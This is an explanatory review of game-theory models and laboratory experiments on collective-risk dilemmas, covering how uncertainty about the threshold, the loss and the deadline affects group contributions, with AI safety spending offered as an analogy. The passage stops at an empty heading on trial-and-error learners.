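# Uncertain thresholds and deadlines in collective-risk dilemmas, and their application to AI catastrophe

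## The collective-risk dilemma and what can be uncertain in it

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which a group loses money, for certain or with some probability, unless its members' contributions reach a target. Economists, psychologists and biologists use it as a simple model of disasters that no single party can prevent. Fishing is one example. Many fish species have a critical minimum population, but nobody knows its value or can observe the stock directly (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*). The countries that share a stock all want it to survive, but each would like the others to cut their catch. The question is how much they will give up between them when they don't know how much is enough or how long they have.

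Climate policy has the same structure and prompted most of the experiments. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, give pandemic response and the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI as further examples. For AI, the contribution might be spending on safety or delaying a release, and the loss might be a catastrophe that developers and governments would all share. This application to AI is an analogy, since the players in the experiments were mostly students with a few tens of euros at stake, and hardly any of the experiments concerned AI.

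### Six players and a target of €120

Much of this literature starts from an experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six students formed a group, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to the others, and then everyone saw what each anonymous player had given. If the account held at least €120 at the end, all six kept their remaining money. If it held less, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. The experimenters announced the probability beforehand.

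Reaching the target takes half of all the money in the game, or €20 per player. The expected earnings below assume that all players contribute the same amount.

| Probability of loss | Each player expects, if nobody gives | Each player keeps, if all give €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | none |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 50% |

At 90% the groups that failed came close, as Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*.

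*Avoiding disastrous climate change is possible but not inevitable* (Barrett, 2011) shows that incentives can explain some of the results in the last column. At 10% risk, a group that gives nothing expects to keep €216 between its members, against €120 if it averts the disaster, so giving nothing was the sensible choice. At 50%, the two amounts are equal, and only a dislike of risk favours the safe €120. Incentives don't explain why half of the 90% groups missed the target, since they could expect to keep only €24 by giving nothing and €120 by reaching it.

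### Why giving nothing and reaching the target can both be equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. To find the equilibria here, we can treat the ten rounds as a single choice of how much to give in total. This is a simplification because the repeated game has more equilibria, but players are paid only once, at the end. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) analyses the game in much the same way.

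Suppose all six players give nothing. If one of them contributed, she could give at most €40, which would leave the group €80 short, and her money would be wasted. So no player gains by contributing alone, whatever the level of risk.

Now suppose all six players give €20. If one of them gives even €2 less, the total falls to €118 and the group misses the target, so a player who gives less than €20 does best to give nothing and keep her whole €40. At 90% risk, that €40 is worth €4 on average, against the €20 she keeps by paying her share. Giving more than €20 would only reduce what she keeps. She therefore has no reason to change her contribution, and reaching the target exactly is an equilibrium too. At 50% risk, she is indifferent between giving €20 and giving nothing. At 10%, her €40 is worth €36 on average, so she stops paying and the safe equilibrium disappears.

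The €120 need not come in equal parts. At 90% risk, a player would give up to €36 rather than see the group fail, so it is also an equilibrium for four players to give €30 each and two to give nothing. Players can thus agree that the target is worth reaching and still hold out to contribute less themselves. The equal split is obvious, which makes it a focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to think of it.

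Milinski's game at 90% risk is not a prisoners' dilemma, although writers on climate usually describe the negotiations as one. In a prisoners' dilemma, each player does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all contributed. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Milinski's game would become a prisoners' dilemma if the experimenters dropped the target and the disaster, doubled every euro in the account and split the result equally. A player who gives €1 then gets back 33 cents, whatever the others do, so she does best by giving nothing. But if all six gave everything, each would go home with €80.

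By contrast, when the target is known and the risk is high, the players face a coordination game, a game with several equilibria in which contributing is worthwhile only if enough others contribute. No player can be sure what the other five will do. This explains the puzzle of the 90% groups without assuming that the students reasoned badly. A player who doubts the others has good reason to keep her money, and a group of such players loses nearly everything.

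Some later evidence fits this. In 2011 Tavoni and colleagues ran a version at 50% risk in which, for one set of groups, a computer made every player give €2 in each of the first three rounds. After that, giving nothing more was worth €17 on average, while giving enough to reach the target left a sure €20. Five of ten groups reached the target, against one in ten in Milinski's 50% condition. Barrett credits both the better incentive and the precedent of equal €2 payments. When players could also announce non-binding pledges, seven of ten groups succeeded. The difference between five and seven groups is weak evidence that pledges help, but it is in the direction one would expect if the obstacle is coordination.

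### The chance of being pivotal

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) reduces the game to one decision, which makes it possible to calculate exactly when contributing raises a player's expected payoff. Players are drawn at random from a population into groups of *N*. Each player has an endowment *b* and either contributes a fixed fraction *c* of it, paying *cb*, or contributes nothing. If at least *M* players in the group contribute, everyone keeps the endowment, less any contribution. If fewer do, everyone loses the endowment with probability *r*.

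Take one player and count the contributors among the other *N* − 1. If there are already *M* or more, the group is safe without her, and contributing costs her *cb* for nothing. If there are *M* − 2 or fewer, the group fails even with her, and again she is out *cb*. Only if exactly *M* − 1 others contribute does her choice matter. Then she is pivotal: her contribution removes a probability *r* of losing *b*, which is worth *rb*. Write *P* for the chance that she is pivotal. On average, contributing changes her payoff by

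*b* × (*r* × *P* − *c*).

So a player gains by contributing when *r* times the chance of being pivotal exceeds *c*. The size of the endowment does not affect this condition, so doubling everyone's stakes makes no difference if the cost of contributing also doubles.

With *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9, contributing raises a player's expected payoff only if her chance of being pivotal exceeds 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. For example, a player with €40 pays €4 to contribute and saves an expected €36 when she is pivotal.

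A player's contribution is decisive when exactly *M* − 1 of her *N* − 1 partners contribute. If a share *x* of a large population contributes, the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. For groups of six that need three contributors, it is 10*x*²(1 − *x*)³.

| Share of the population that contributes | Chance of being pivotal | Average gain from contributing, as a share of the endowment |
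|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | −8% |
| 20% | 20% | +8% |
| 40% | 35% | +21% |
| 60% | 23% | +11% |
| 80% | 5% | −5% |

A player gains by contributing when between roughly 13% and 72% of the population contributes. Below that range, most groups are too far short of the threshold for her contribution to make up the difference, and above it, most groups reach the threshold without her. The chance that her contribution is decisive never exceeds about 35% in this example, so with *c* = 0.1 and a risk below about 29%, she loses by contributing whatever the others do.

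Cooperation is harder in large groups. If a group has 48 members and needs 24 contributors, the chance of being pivotal peaks at about 12%, barely over the 11% needed in the example. Santos and Pacheco compared groups of 4 to 48 and found less cooperation in the larger ones, whether the required number stayed at two or at half the group. They concluded that several agreements among small groups may do better than one world summit.

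The model and Milinski's experiment define losses differently, which changes the break-even point for contributing. In the model, a contributor pays *cb* and, if disaster strikes, also loses the full *b*. Milinski's players could lose only the money they had not contributed. At 90% risk, the model's rule requires a 56% chance of being pivotal to justify contributing half the endowment. In Milinski's game, suppose a player is choosing between €0 and €20 and expects the other five to give either exactly €100 or less. She breaks even by contributing if she puts the chance of €100 at only one in nine, because if the others fall short she would probably have lost the €20 anyway. The model's rule therefore describes the logic of the laboratory game reasonably well, but does not give its exact break-even point.

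### Copying in place of calculation

Santos and Pacheco use an evolutionary game model, in which strategies that earn more are copied more often. The model doesn't require players to compute binomial probabilities, which students don't do and governments may not do either. The evolution can be cultural rather than biological, with beliefs and norms changing over time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes.

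A player decides whether to copy another player, picked at random, by comparing how well their two strategies are doing. If both earn the same, the player switches to the other's strategy with probability one half. The further ahead the other is, the more likely the switch. At the strength of copying that Santos and Pacheco mostly use, the probability is about 62% if the other is ahead by a tenth of the endowment and 38% if the other is behind by the same amount, so players sometimes copy a worse strategy.

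Within any one group, a contributor earns less than a free rider, who enjoys the same safety and contributes nothing. Santos and Pacheco infer that rational players in the one-shot game would all withhold. That seems too quick, since a pivotal player who withholds makes her group miss the threshold and loses the safety she hoped to enjoy. Their own result depends on this effect. Across the whole population, contributors can earn more on average than free riders, because a contributor's group is more likely to succeed. Players copy strategies according to these averages, and the difference between them is exactly *b*(*rP* − *c*), so the pivotality rule governs the outcome even if no player knows it.

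In the example with six players, a population that starts with fewer than about 13% contributors ends up with none. A population that starts above that level moves towards 72% contributors and stays near it. At 72%, more than a quarter of the players free-ride, but about 95% of groups still reach the required three contributors. The 13% mark is the evolutionary counterpart of the assurance problem in Milinski's game. Cooperation sustains itself once enough people contribute, but people first have to bring it to that level.

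Small populations can reach cooperation more easily. Santos and Pacheco simulated 50 players who made copying errors and occasionally switched strategies at random. When the risk was high, these errors and switches moved the population past the barrier, and contributors were in the majority most of the time, regardless of how many there were at the start. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because the result requires a long series of dilemmas in which failed groups survive to copy successful ones, and some disasters do not allow that. Santos and Pacheco themselves call the model a "bare metaphor" and note that real parties are better informed and can choose how much to give.

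### Impact, threshold and timing

In the games described so far, the players know the rules. A 90% probability of loss leaves them unsure whether disaster will strike, but they know that probability, the size of the loss, the target and which round is the last. Experimenters have separately made the size of the loss, the target and the final round uncertain.

Impact uncertainty means that players do not know how much they will lose if the group's contributions fall short of the threshold needed to avert the loss. In one treatment of their experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg replaced a fixed loss of €15 per player with an amount between €10 and €20, which a spinning wheel determined after everyone had contributed.

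Under threshold uncertainty, the players know only a range or a probability distribution for the threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups that the target was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 240, and drew the number at the end of the game. They otherwise kept Milinski's stakes, but in dollars. In Santos and Pacheco's terms, the unknown is *M*, on which the chance of being pivotal depends.

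Timing uncertainty is uncertainty about the round by which the group must have reached the target, so it can arise only in games with more than one round. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) kept the target at 120 units and used a virtual die to decide when the game ended. The die was rolled after each round from the eighth onwards, and a one or a two ended the game. The players knew that the game would last ten rounds on average, but not whether theirs would stop at eight or run to fifteen.

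## When the threshold is unknown

Players contribute about as much when they do not know how large a loss will be as when they do, but they may contribute far too little when they do not know how much is needed to prevent it. The second finding comes from the best-known experiment on the question, which Barrett and Dannenberg ran in 2012 with 400 students in Magdeburg. A later experiment in Vienna with a very similar design did not reproduce it.

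### The chips game

The Magdeburg students played in groups of ten. Each had 20 poker chips to contribute or keep for cash. Ten of the chips were worth €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. In the basic version the threshold was 150 chips. The ten players had only 100 cheap chips between them, so they also had to contribute some of their €1 chips to reach it.

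The students contributed only once. Beforehand, each proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither were binding. The students had already played five practice rounds with changing partners.

When the threshold is known, this is a coordination game. Suppose all ten players plan to give 15 chips. A player who gives nothing saves €6 and forgoes the €0.75 her own chips would have paid her, so she gains €5.25. But she also brings the €15 loss on herself and everyone else. In the second version the size of the loss was uncertain, but that doesn't change the incentive, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than she would gain. In the third version a spinning wheel set the threshold, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in the fourth it set both the threshold and the loss. Ten groups played each version.

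| Unknown to the players | Chips pledged per group | Chips given per group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Threshold | 158 | 77.2 | 1 group had a 7% chance of avoiding the loss, 9 had none |
| Both | 155 | 79.9 | 3 groups had a chance of 9% to 20%, 7 had none |

Students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but gave only about half of what they had pledged. Had they kept their pledges, the average group would have had about a 58% chance of reaching the threshold. When the threshold was known, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one student in each gave much less. When it was unknown, 82% gave less than they had pledged.

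Misjudging the odds does not seem to be the reason. The students' guesses about the threshold were close to the true average, whereas in other experiments people who are unsure of the size of a shared resource tend to overestimate it and take too much. The more risk-averse students also contributed no more than the rest. In the questionnaire, students described their proposals as a way of getting others to contribute. Only 29% proposed 200 chips, the total needed to guarantee safety, apparently because a lower figure seemed more credible.

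### Why the expensive chips stop paying

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip given within that range raises the group's chance of safety by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to a player with €15 at stake. With the usual €0.05 return, she gets back €0.20 from a chip that costs her €1, so she loses €0.80 by giving it. The group gets back €2, because all ten members benefit. Each player would be €14 better off if everyone gave all their chips than if nobody gave any.

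A cheap chip costs €0.10 and, like an expensive one, returns €0.20 when it reduces the risk. It does so only if the total is above 100, which is impossible without expensive chips. At or below 100, a cheap chip returns only €0.05, so it loses money too. Players who care only about their own money therefore give nothing, and the coordination game becomes a prisoners' dilemma. In terms of the pivotality rule, a chip that could be certain to decide the outcome at a known threshold now has about a one in a hundred chance of deciding it.

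The students only partly followed this logic. About 30% gave nothing, but 36% gave exactly ten chips. Ten cheap chips cost a player €1, return €0.50 to her and bring the other nine €4.50 between them, so giving them was an inexpensive way to be generous, though it did nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

### How narrow the range has to be

The narrower the range, the more each chip reduces the risk. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated where the incentive changes. Write *X* for the loss, *c*<sub>B</sub> for the cost of an expensive chip and *b* for what each chip pays every player. Suppose the group is about to give just enough to be safe wherever the threshold lies. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves *c*<sub>B</sub> and forgoes *b*. She also raises the probability of losing *X* by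 1 divided by the width of the range. Holding back does not pay as long as

*X* / width ≥ *c*<sub>B</sub> − *b*, or width ≤ *X* / (*c*<sub>B</sub> − *b*).

With a loss of €15, a cost of €1 per chip and a return of €0.05 per chip, full safety is an equilibrium if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If the range is wider, the only equilibrium is to give nothing.

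The 2014 experiment tested this on five ranges, all centred on 150 chips, again with ten groups for each.

| Threshold | Width of range | Return to the giver of a €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 if the chip is decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | 4 for certain, 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
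| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | none (1 had a 7% chance) | 18% |

Outcomes change sharply between a width of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that groups facing the range of 10 had an average chance of about 75% of avoiding catastrophe. Cutting the uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 made players more honest about their pledges, but it didn't help any group avoid catastrophe. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they are presumably the same groups, in which case they don't count as a replication.

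The formula also implies that the dividing line rises with the size of the loss. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, the line would be at 100 chips, and full safety would be an equilibrium even with the widest range. Giving nothing would also remain an equilibrium, so players would still have to trust each other. A wide range of possible thresholds therefore does not by itself make the problem a prisoners' dilemma, which matters for any catastrophe whose damage would be very large compared with the cost of preventing it. Neither experiment tested the effect of a larger loss, because the average loss was €15 throughout.

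### The Vienna experiment

The later experiment, published in 2024, involved 580 students in Vienna. It kept the groups of ten, the 20 chips, the €15 loss and the non-binding pledges. Some groups played under the Magdeburg rule, summation, by which only the group's total contribution counts. With a known threshold of 150, six of ten groups reached it. With an unknown threshold between 100 and 200, the average chance of success was 50%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten groups per condition, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but it is unlikely to have missed a drop from 80% to almost nothing. An average chance of 50% also means that groups gave about 150 chips, nearly twice as many as in Magdeburg.

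The researchers point to pledges to explain the difference between the cities. Students in both cities promised similar amounts under the wide range, but those in Vienna gave on average about what they had promised. This shows that the cities differed in how well students kept their pledges, but it doesn't really explain the difference in contributions, because keeping a high pledge and contributing a lot are nearly the same act. It remains unclear why the Vienna students kept their pledges.

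The practice rounds may explain the difference. The Magdeburg students had played five of them and could have learned that others break their promises. The Vienna students had none, and the one round they played before the pledges gave them no feedback. Barrett and Dannenberg found no correlation between what students gave in practice and in the real game. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the Magdeburg students may all have learned the same lesson. If experience is the cause, the Magdeburg result is probably the better guide to parties who have dealt with each other for years, and the Vienna result to parties meeting for the first time.

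Keeping a pledge was also cheaper in Vienna, where an expensive chip cost €0.50, half the Magdeburg price. Under the wide range, each chip still returned €0.20 to its giver, so giving all ten expensive chips cost a player €3 on balance instead of €8. The lower price also moves the dividing line to 15/0.45, or about 33 chips. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, the Vienna groups had an average chance of success of 74%, while every Magdeburg group failed. The formula predicts that full safety is an equilibrium at that range in Vienna but not in Magdeburg. The real conflict is at the wide range, because 100 chips is far beyond the line in both cities.

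Other groups in Vienna played under the weakest-link rule, where every member must contribute at least the required level for the group to succeed. Uncertainty about that level greatly reduced success. When it was known to be 15 chips, nine of ten groups succeeded. The average chance of success fell to 46% when the level could be anywhere from 14 to 16, and to 15% when it could be anywhere from 10 to 20.

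One would not expect this from incentives alone. If the other nine players all give the same number of chips within the wide range, one chip less from the tenth lowers everyone's chance by about nine percentage points. That costs her about €1.40 and saves her at most €0.50, so she does best to match the others. Average contributions in fact barely changed. But a few low contributors are enough to make a group fail, and the other players cannot make up for them. The share of players who gave fewer than 15 chips rose from 1% with the known level to 17% with the wide range. At 17%, only about one in six randomly drawn groups of ten would contain no such player.

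Pledges helped groups reach a known threshold, whether the total contribution counted (summation) or the lowest one did (weakest link). In the round without pledges, only 30% of groups reached it under each rule. With pledges, 60% did under summation and 90% under weakest link.

In all these games the players knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested Milinski's game with the odds hidden as well. Contributions averaged €83, compared with €101 when the odds were known and €121 when the threshold was known, though the gap between €83 and €101 could be due to chance. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) found that 256 Colombian fishers took fewer fish in a game when a threshold might apply. However, the fishers were unsure whether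 there would be a threshold, while the students were unsure where it would lie.

### Whether learning the threshold helps

If a narrow range restores cooperation, better science might do so too by narrowing the range, but news about a threshold usually arrives after people have begun to act. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore introduced such news during Milinski's ten-round game. Before the sixth round, some of the groups that had started with the $0–240 range learned without forewarning that it had narrowed. Each condition had ten groups.

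| Threshold | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120, known from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The less precise warning made no clear difference. The more precise warning led groups to give significantly more in the second half of the game. Their chance of safety rose from 42% to 61%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

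Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that the initial uncertainty undermined cooperation, but the effect seems milder under their own model. To be certain of safety across the full range of possible thresholds, the players would have had to give away all $240, leaving nothing to protect. In the model, the best total for the group was about $107, and the groups gave $101. They were much less safe than groups that knew the threshold, but mostly because safety cost too much.

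After the precise warning, complete safety was the best outcome for the group and cost $22 per player, but only two of ten groups paid for it. The incentives again explain why. When the group has contributed $124, the reduction in risk from another dollar is worth about 72 cents to a player. Giving that dollar costs her about 71 cents on average, because she would lose 90% of it anyway if the group failed. At $130, another dollar costs her more than 90 cents and brings her less than 70. So contributions stop at about the point where another dollar is no longer worth its cost to the player who gives it, even though it would also benefit the other five players.

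In that experiment the information was free and reached everybody. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2026) model what happens when players have to buy it. They take Santos and Pacheco's evolutionary game with groups of eight and make the required number of contributors uncertain. If every number from zero to eight is equally likely, a player's contribution has a one-in-nine chance of being decisive whatever the others do, so the players have nothing left to coordinate on. If contributing costs a tenth of the endowment, a player gains by it only when the risk of loss exceeds 90%.

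A player may pay to learn the threshold before she decides whether to contribute. In this model, the information is never worth more to her than the cost of contributing. If she would have contributed anyway, the most it can do is save her a useless contribution. If she would not have contributed, the information lets her contribute only when doing so would benefit her. Her expected gain from this is no larger than the expected loss from contributing when it would not benefit her, because otherwise she would have contributed without the information. That loss can't exceed the cost of contributing.

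For example, suppose a player with €40 can contribute €4, the risk is 90% and two thresholds are equally likely. At one threshold she has an even chance of being pivotal, so contributing gains her €14 on average. At the other she is never pivotal, so contributing loses her €4. Contributing without knowing the threshold gains her €5 on average, and contributing only at the first threshold gains her €7. She should therefore pay at most €2 to find out which threshold applies, even though €40 is at stake.

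Whether a market for such information helps groups succeed therefore depends on the price. When the information cost 1% of the endowment, groups succeeded more often than without it at almost every level of risk, but when it cost 10%, as much as contributing, they succeeded less often. These results depend partly on how the model's buyers behave. They compare the threshold with a fixed reference point and ignore whether their own contribution is likely to be pivotal, so they earn less than the best simple strategy even before paying for the information. Their contributions still help many groups succeed.

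Sharing information makes a bigger difference. If one buyer's information reaches her whole group, cooperation takes hold at a lower level of risk. Below that level, buyers earn less than the players who rely on them, and each would rather someone else paid. Above it, buyers earn more on average, because players who wait for others to buy are sometimes left without information and then do not contribute.

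Some experimental evidence suggests that information can help even when players keep its content to themselves. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) had pairs of players contribute towards a threshold that was either low or high. The pairs succeeded 27% of the time without information and 39% when each player could privately buy a signal that was right 90% of the time. Success rose to 50% when players could also see whether their partner had bought a signal, though not what it revealed. Buying one visibly seems to have shown a willingness to contribute. However, two players with a shared bonus are in a very different situation from ten facing a loss, and Stangenberg and Xu cite an experiment by Deb and colleagues in which buying information made groups of four with unequal risks do worse.

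Groups that share information about the threshold are also vulnerable to false reports. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues let this information spread through a network, fewer players paid for it and more groups succeeded. Random errors in passing it on did little harm, but false reports that no contributions were needed reduced success, especially when they came from the best-connected players. These reports spread furthest where few players had bought the true figure, so groups that saved money by relying on shared information were more exposed to lies.

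## When the deadline is unknown

A group that knows exactly how much it must give may still not know how long it has. Players who know the deadline tend to give late. The main experiment on unknown deadlines tested 246 people in Brussels. Players who didn't know the deadline gave earlier but shared the cost less equally. Their groups may also have failed more often, though the evidence for that is weak.

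### Why players wait when they know the deadline

Milinski's players could give at most €4 per round, so a group of six could reach the €120 target in five rounds. If all six give nothing in the first five rounds, each must then give €4 in every remaining round. Nobody can free-ride at that point, because the others cannot make up the difference and the group would miss the target. A player who gives early loses this protection against free-riding, since the others can then give less and leave her to cover the gap.

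*The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this reasoning with an older idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. He suggested that parties who distrust each other should split a large contribution into small instalments, so that each can test the others' good faith at little risk. Players who followed his advice would give steadily from the start.

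In evolutionary simulations, players' behavior fell between giving early and waiting, but closer to waiting. In the simplest version, two players each need to give half of their money and can do so in either of two rounds. When failure carried an 80% risk of loss, more than 95% of randomly chosen starting populations learned to reach the target, compared with 63% when there was only one round. So having time to react to each other helps players cooperate, but it also leads them to delay. When failure meant certain loss, they were twice as likely to give in the second round as in the first.

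Extra rounds help even though players hardly use the early ones. Hilbe and colleagues explain that early contributions start cooperation by bringing in players who give only if others do. Once most players cooperate, those who give late do better because they are harder to exploit.

Milinski's students also gave more in the second half of the game, though they delayed less than the simulated players. They played only once, so they had no chance to learn that waiting is advantageous. Some may also have felt they ought to give a fair amount each round.

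### When disaster can strike in any round

Waiting is safe only if players know when the loss will come. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) models games of up to four rounds, mostly with two players, in which the risk falls as contributions add up. Depending on the game, the loss can occur in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one random round. Players wait when the loss can occur only in the last round and the risk drops sharply at a threshold. If it can occur in every round or in a random round, contributing early does better.

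The payoff formula shows why. Take two rounds, with a possible loss in each. A player starts with wealth *W* and gives *c*<sub>1</sub> and then *c*<sub>2</sub>. A disaster takes a fraction *α* of what she has left, and its probability is *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first round and *p*<sub>2</sub> in the second. On average she ends up with

(1 − *αp*<sub>2</sub>) × [(1 − *αp*<sub>1</sub>)(*W* − *c*<sub>1</sub>) − *c*<sub>2</sub>].

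An early contribution lowers both *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, while a late one lowers only *p*<sub>2</sub>. The early contribution is also cheaper, because the player might have lost that money anyway. If she has an even chance of losing everything in the first round, a euro given before that risk costs her on average half as much as a euro given after it.

Giving early was still the better strategy when one player was richer than the other. But in most versions of this model, even a small contribution makes a player somewhat safer. In a collective-risk dilemma with a sharp threshold, an early contribution gives no protection unless the others contribute the rest in time.

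### The Brussels experiment

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested such a game in their 2020 experiment. They repeated Milinski's game at 90% risk, with the same choice of 0, 2 or 4 per round and the same target of 120, but in units worth €0.75 instead of euros. Players saw what each of the others had given in the previous round but had to track the total themselves. The instructions did not mention climate change.

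In one treatment the game always ended after round 10. In the low-uncertainty treatment, a die roll could end it after round 8 or any later round, with a one-in-three chance each time. In the high-uncertainty treatment, a die roll could end it after round 6 or any later round, with a one-in-five chance each time. The average length was ten rounds in all three treatments.

The average game length is a poor guide to how fast a group has to give, because a few very long games pull it up, while most games with an uncertain end stop before round 10. To be sure of reaching 120 in time, a group has to plan for the shortest possible game, and it can give at most 24 in a round.

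| Deadline | Needed per round to be safe | Chance that a game lasts ten rounds | Groups that reached 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 12 | 100% | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Round 8 or later | 15 | 44% | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Round 6 or later | 20 | 41% | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Groups that knew the deadline gave about 12 units per round, and the successful ones reached the target only in the last round. The groups that failed came close to the target, but they cut their contributions in the last two rounds, while the successful groups raised theirs.

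Under low uncertainty, groups gave close to the safe 15 per round, and the successful ones reached the target by round 8 on average. Under high uncertainty, groups gave even more at the start, but less than the safe 20 per round. The successful groups again needed about eight rounds, and only 64% of such games last that long. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players hesitated to give so much so soon when they could not be sure the others would do the same.

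The fall in success from 67% to 47% may be due to chance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report a p-value of 0.50 in their preprint for a test across the three treatments, so differences at least this large would turn up about half the time even if uncertainty about the deadline had no effect. With so few groups, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Only a fall to about 4 successful groups in 15 under high uncertainty would have been clearly distinguishable from 8 in 12. The results are compatible with anything from a drop of more than 50 percentage points to a modest rise.

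The high-uncertainty groups also had bad luck with the die. Only 7 of the 15 played an eighth round, when about ten were expected to, and their games averaged about 8.5 rounds. Some groups may therefore have failed because their games were unusually short.

### Unequal shares and reciprocity

Fewer players gave exactly the equal share of 20 units when the deadline was uncertain. The table covers successful groups only.

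| Deadline | Gave less than 20 | Gave exactly 20 | Gave more than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 19% | 44% | 38% |
| Round 8 or later | 24% | 31% | 44% |
| Round 6 or later | 31% | 19% | 50% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this polarization and suggest that cautious players plan for a short game while bolder ones count on a long one. The game's arithmetic may also play a part. When the deadline is round 10, a player can give an equal share by giving 2 units in every round, although only 11 of 72 players did so. When the deadline is round 8, an equal share is 2.5 units per round, which the game doesn't allow. Players have to mix twos and fours, and once the group reaches 120, those who gave more fours have given more in total.

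The fall from 44% to 19% could be due to chance, because the figures come from only eight and seven groups, and members of a group influence each other. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if all players had acted independently.

Players in successful groups also seemed to respond to each other more when the deadline was uncertain. In these groups, the correlation between a player's contribution and what the other five had given in the previous round was 0.28 under low uncertainty and 0.27 under high uncertainty, but slightly negative when the deadline was known. In groups that failed, it was close to zero. Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret the positive correlations as reciprocity, with players giving more after the others had given more, and less after the others had given less.

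Contributions could also rise and fall together without anyone reacting to the others, if everyone gives a lot at first and less later. The researchers ran a regression that controlled for the half of the game, the total in the account and the player's remaining money. The others' previous contributions still predicted a player's own when the deadline was uncertain, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. It is harder to tell whether reciprocity made groups succeed, because the experiment did not assign some groups to reciprocate and others not to.

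### Why reciprocators gain ground in the model

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and colleagues built an evolutionary game model with five strategies. Three give a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units). The other two, the reciprocator and the compensator, give 2 in the first round and then respond to the other five players' total from the previous round. A reciprocator gives 4 if that total was at least 10, and otherwise nothing. A compensator gives 4 if it was 10 or less, and otherwise nothing. All players stop giving once the group has reached 120 units.

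Six players who always give 2 units per round need exactly ten rounds to reach the 120-unit target, and they keep 20 units each. Six reciprocators together give 12 units in the first round and 24 in each later one, so they pass the target in round 6 and keep 18 units each. With a known deadline of ten rounds, the steady players do slightly better. When the deadline is highly uncertain, the steady players reach the target in time in 41% of games and earn about 10 units each on average. The reciprocators still keep 18, because even the shortest game is long enough for them to reach the target.

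Reciprocators also lose little when they meet free riders. In a group with five players who never give, a reciprocator gives 2 units in the first round and then stops. At 90% risk this costs her only 0.2 units on average, since she would probably have lost the money anyway. A few reciprocators can therefore survive in a population of free riders until they become common enough to form successful groups.

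Reciprocators are vulnerable to compensators. One compensator among five reciprocators gives 6 units in total, while each reciprocator has to give 26. Compensators therefore spread among reciprocators, free riders then spread among compensators, and reciprocators can return. No strategy takes over permanently, but the population spends more time with reciprocators as the deadline becomes more uncertain. The mixture of strategies also makes contributions more unequal.

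The model fits the experiment partly because the researchers chose strategies that resembled what the students did. The one difference is that uncertainty hardly changes the share of successful groups in the model, whereas in the experiment the share was lower in the high-uncertainty treatment. That drop may be due to chance, so the two results need not conflict. But the model probably overstates success. Under the formula in the preprint by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, a population of players who always give 2 is certain to succeed in every treatment, even though most games with an uncertain deadline end before such players can reach 120.

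### Players that learn by trial and error

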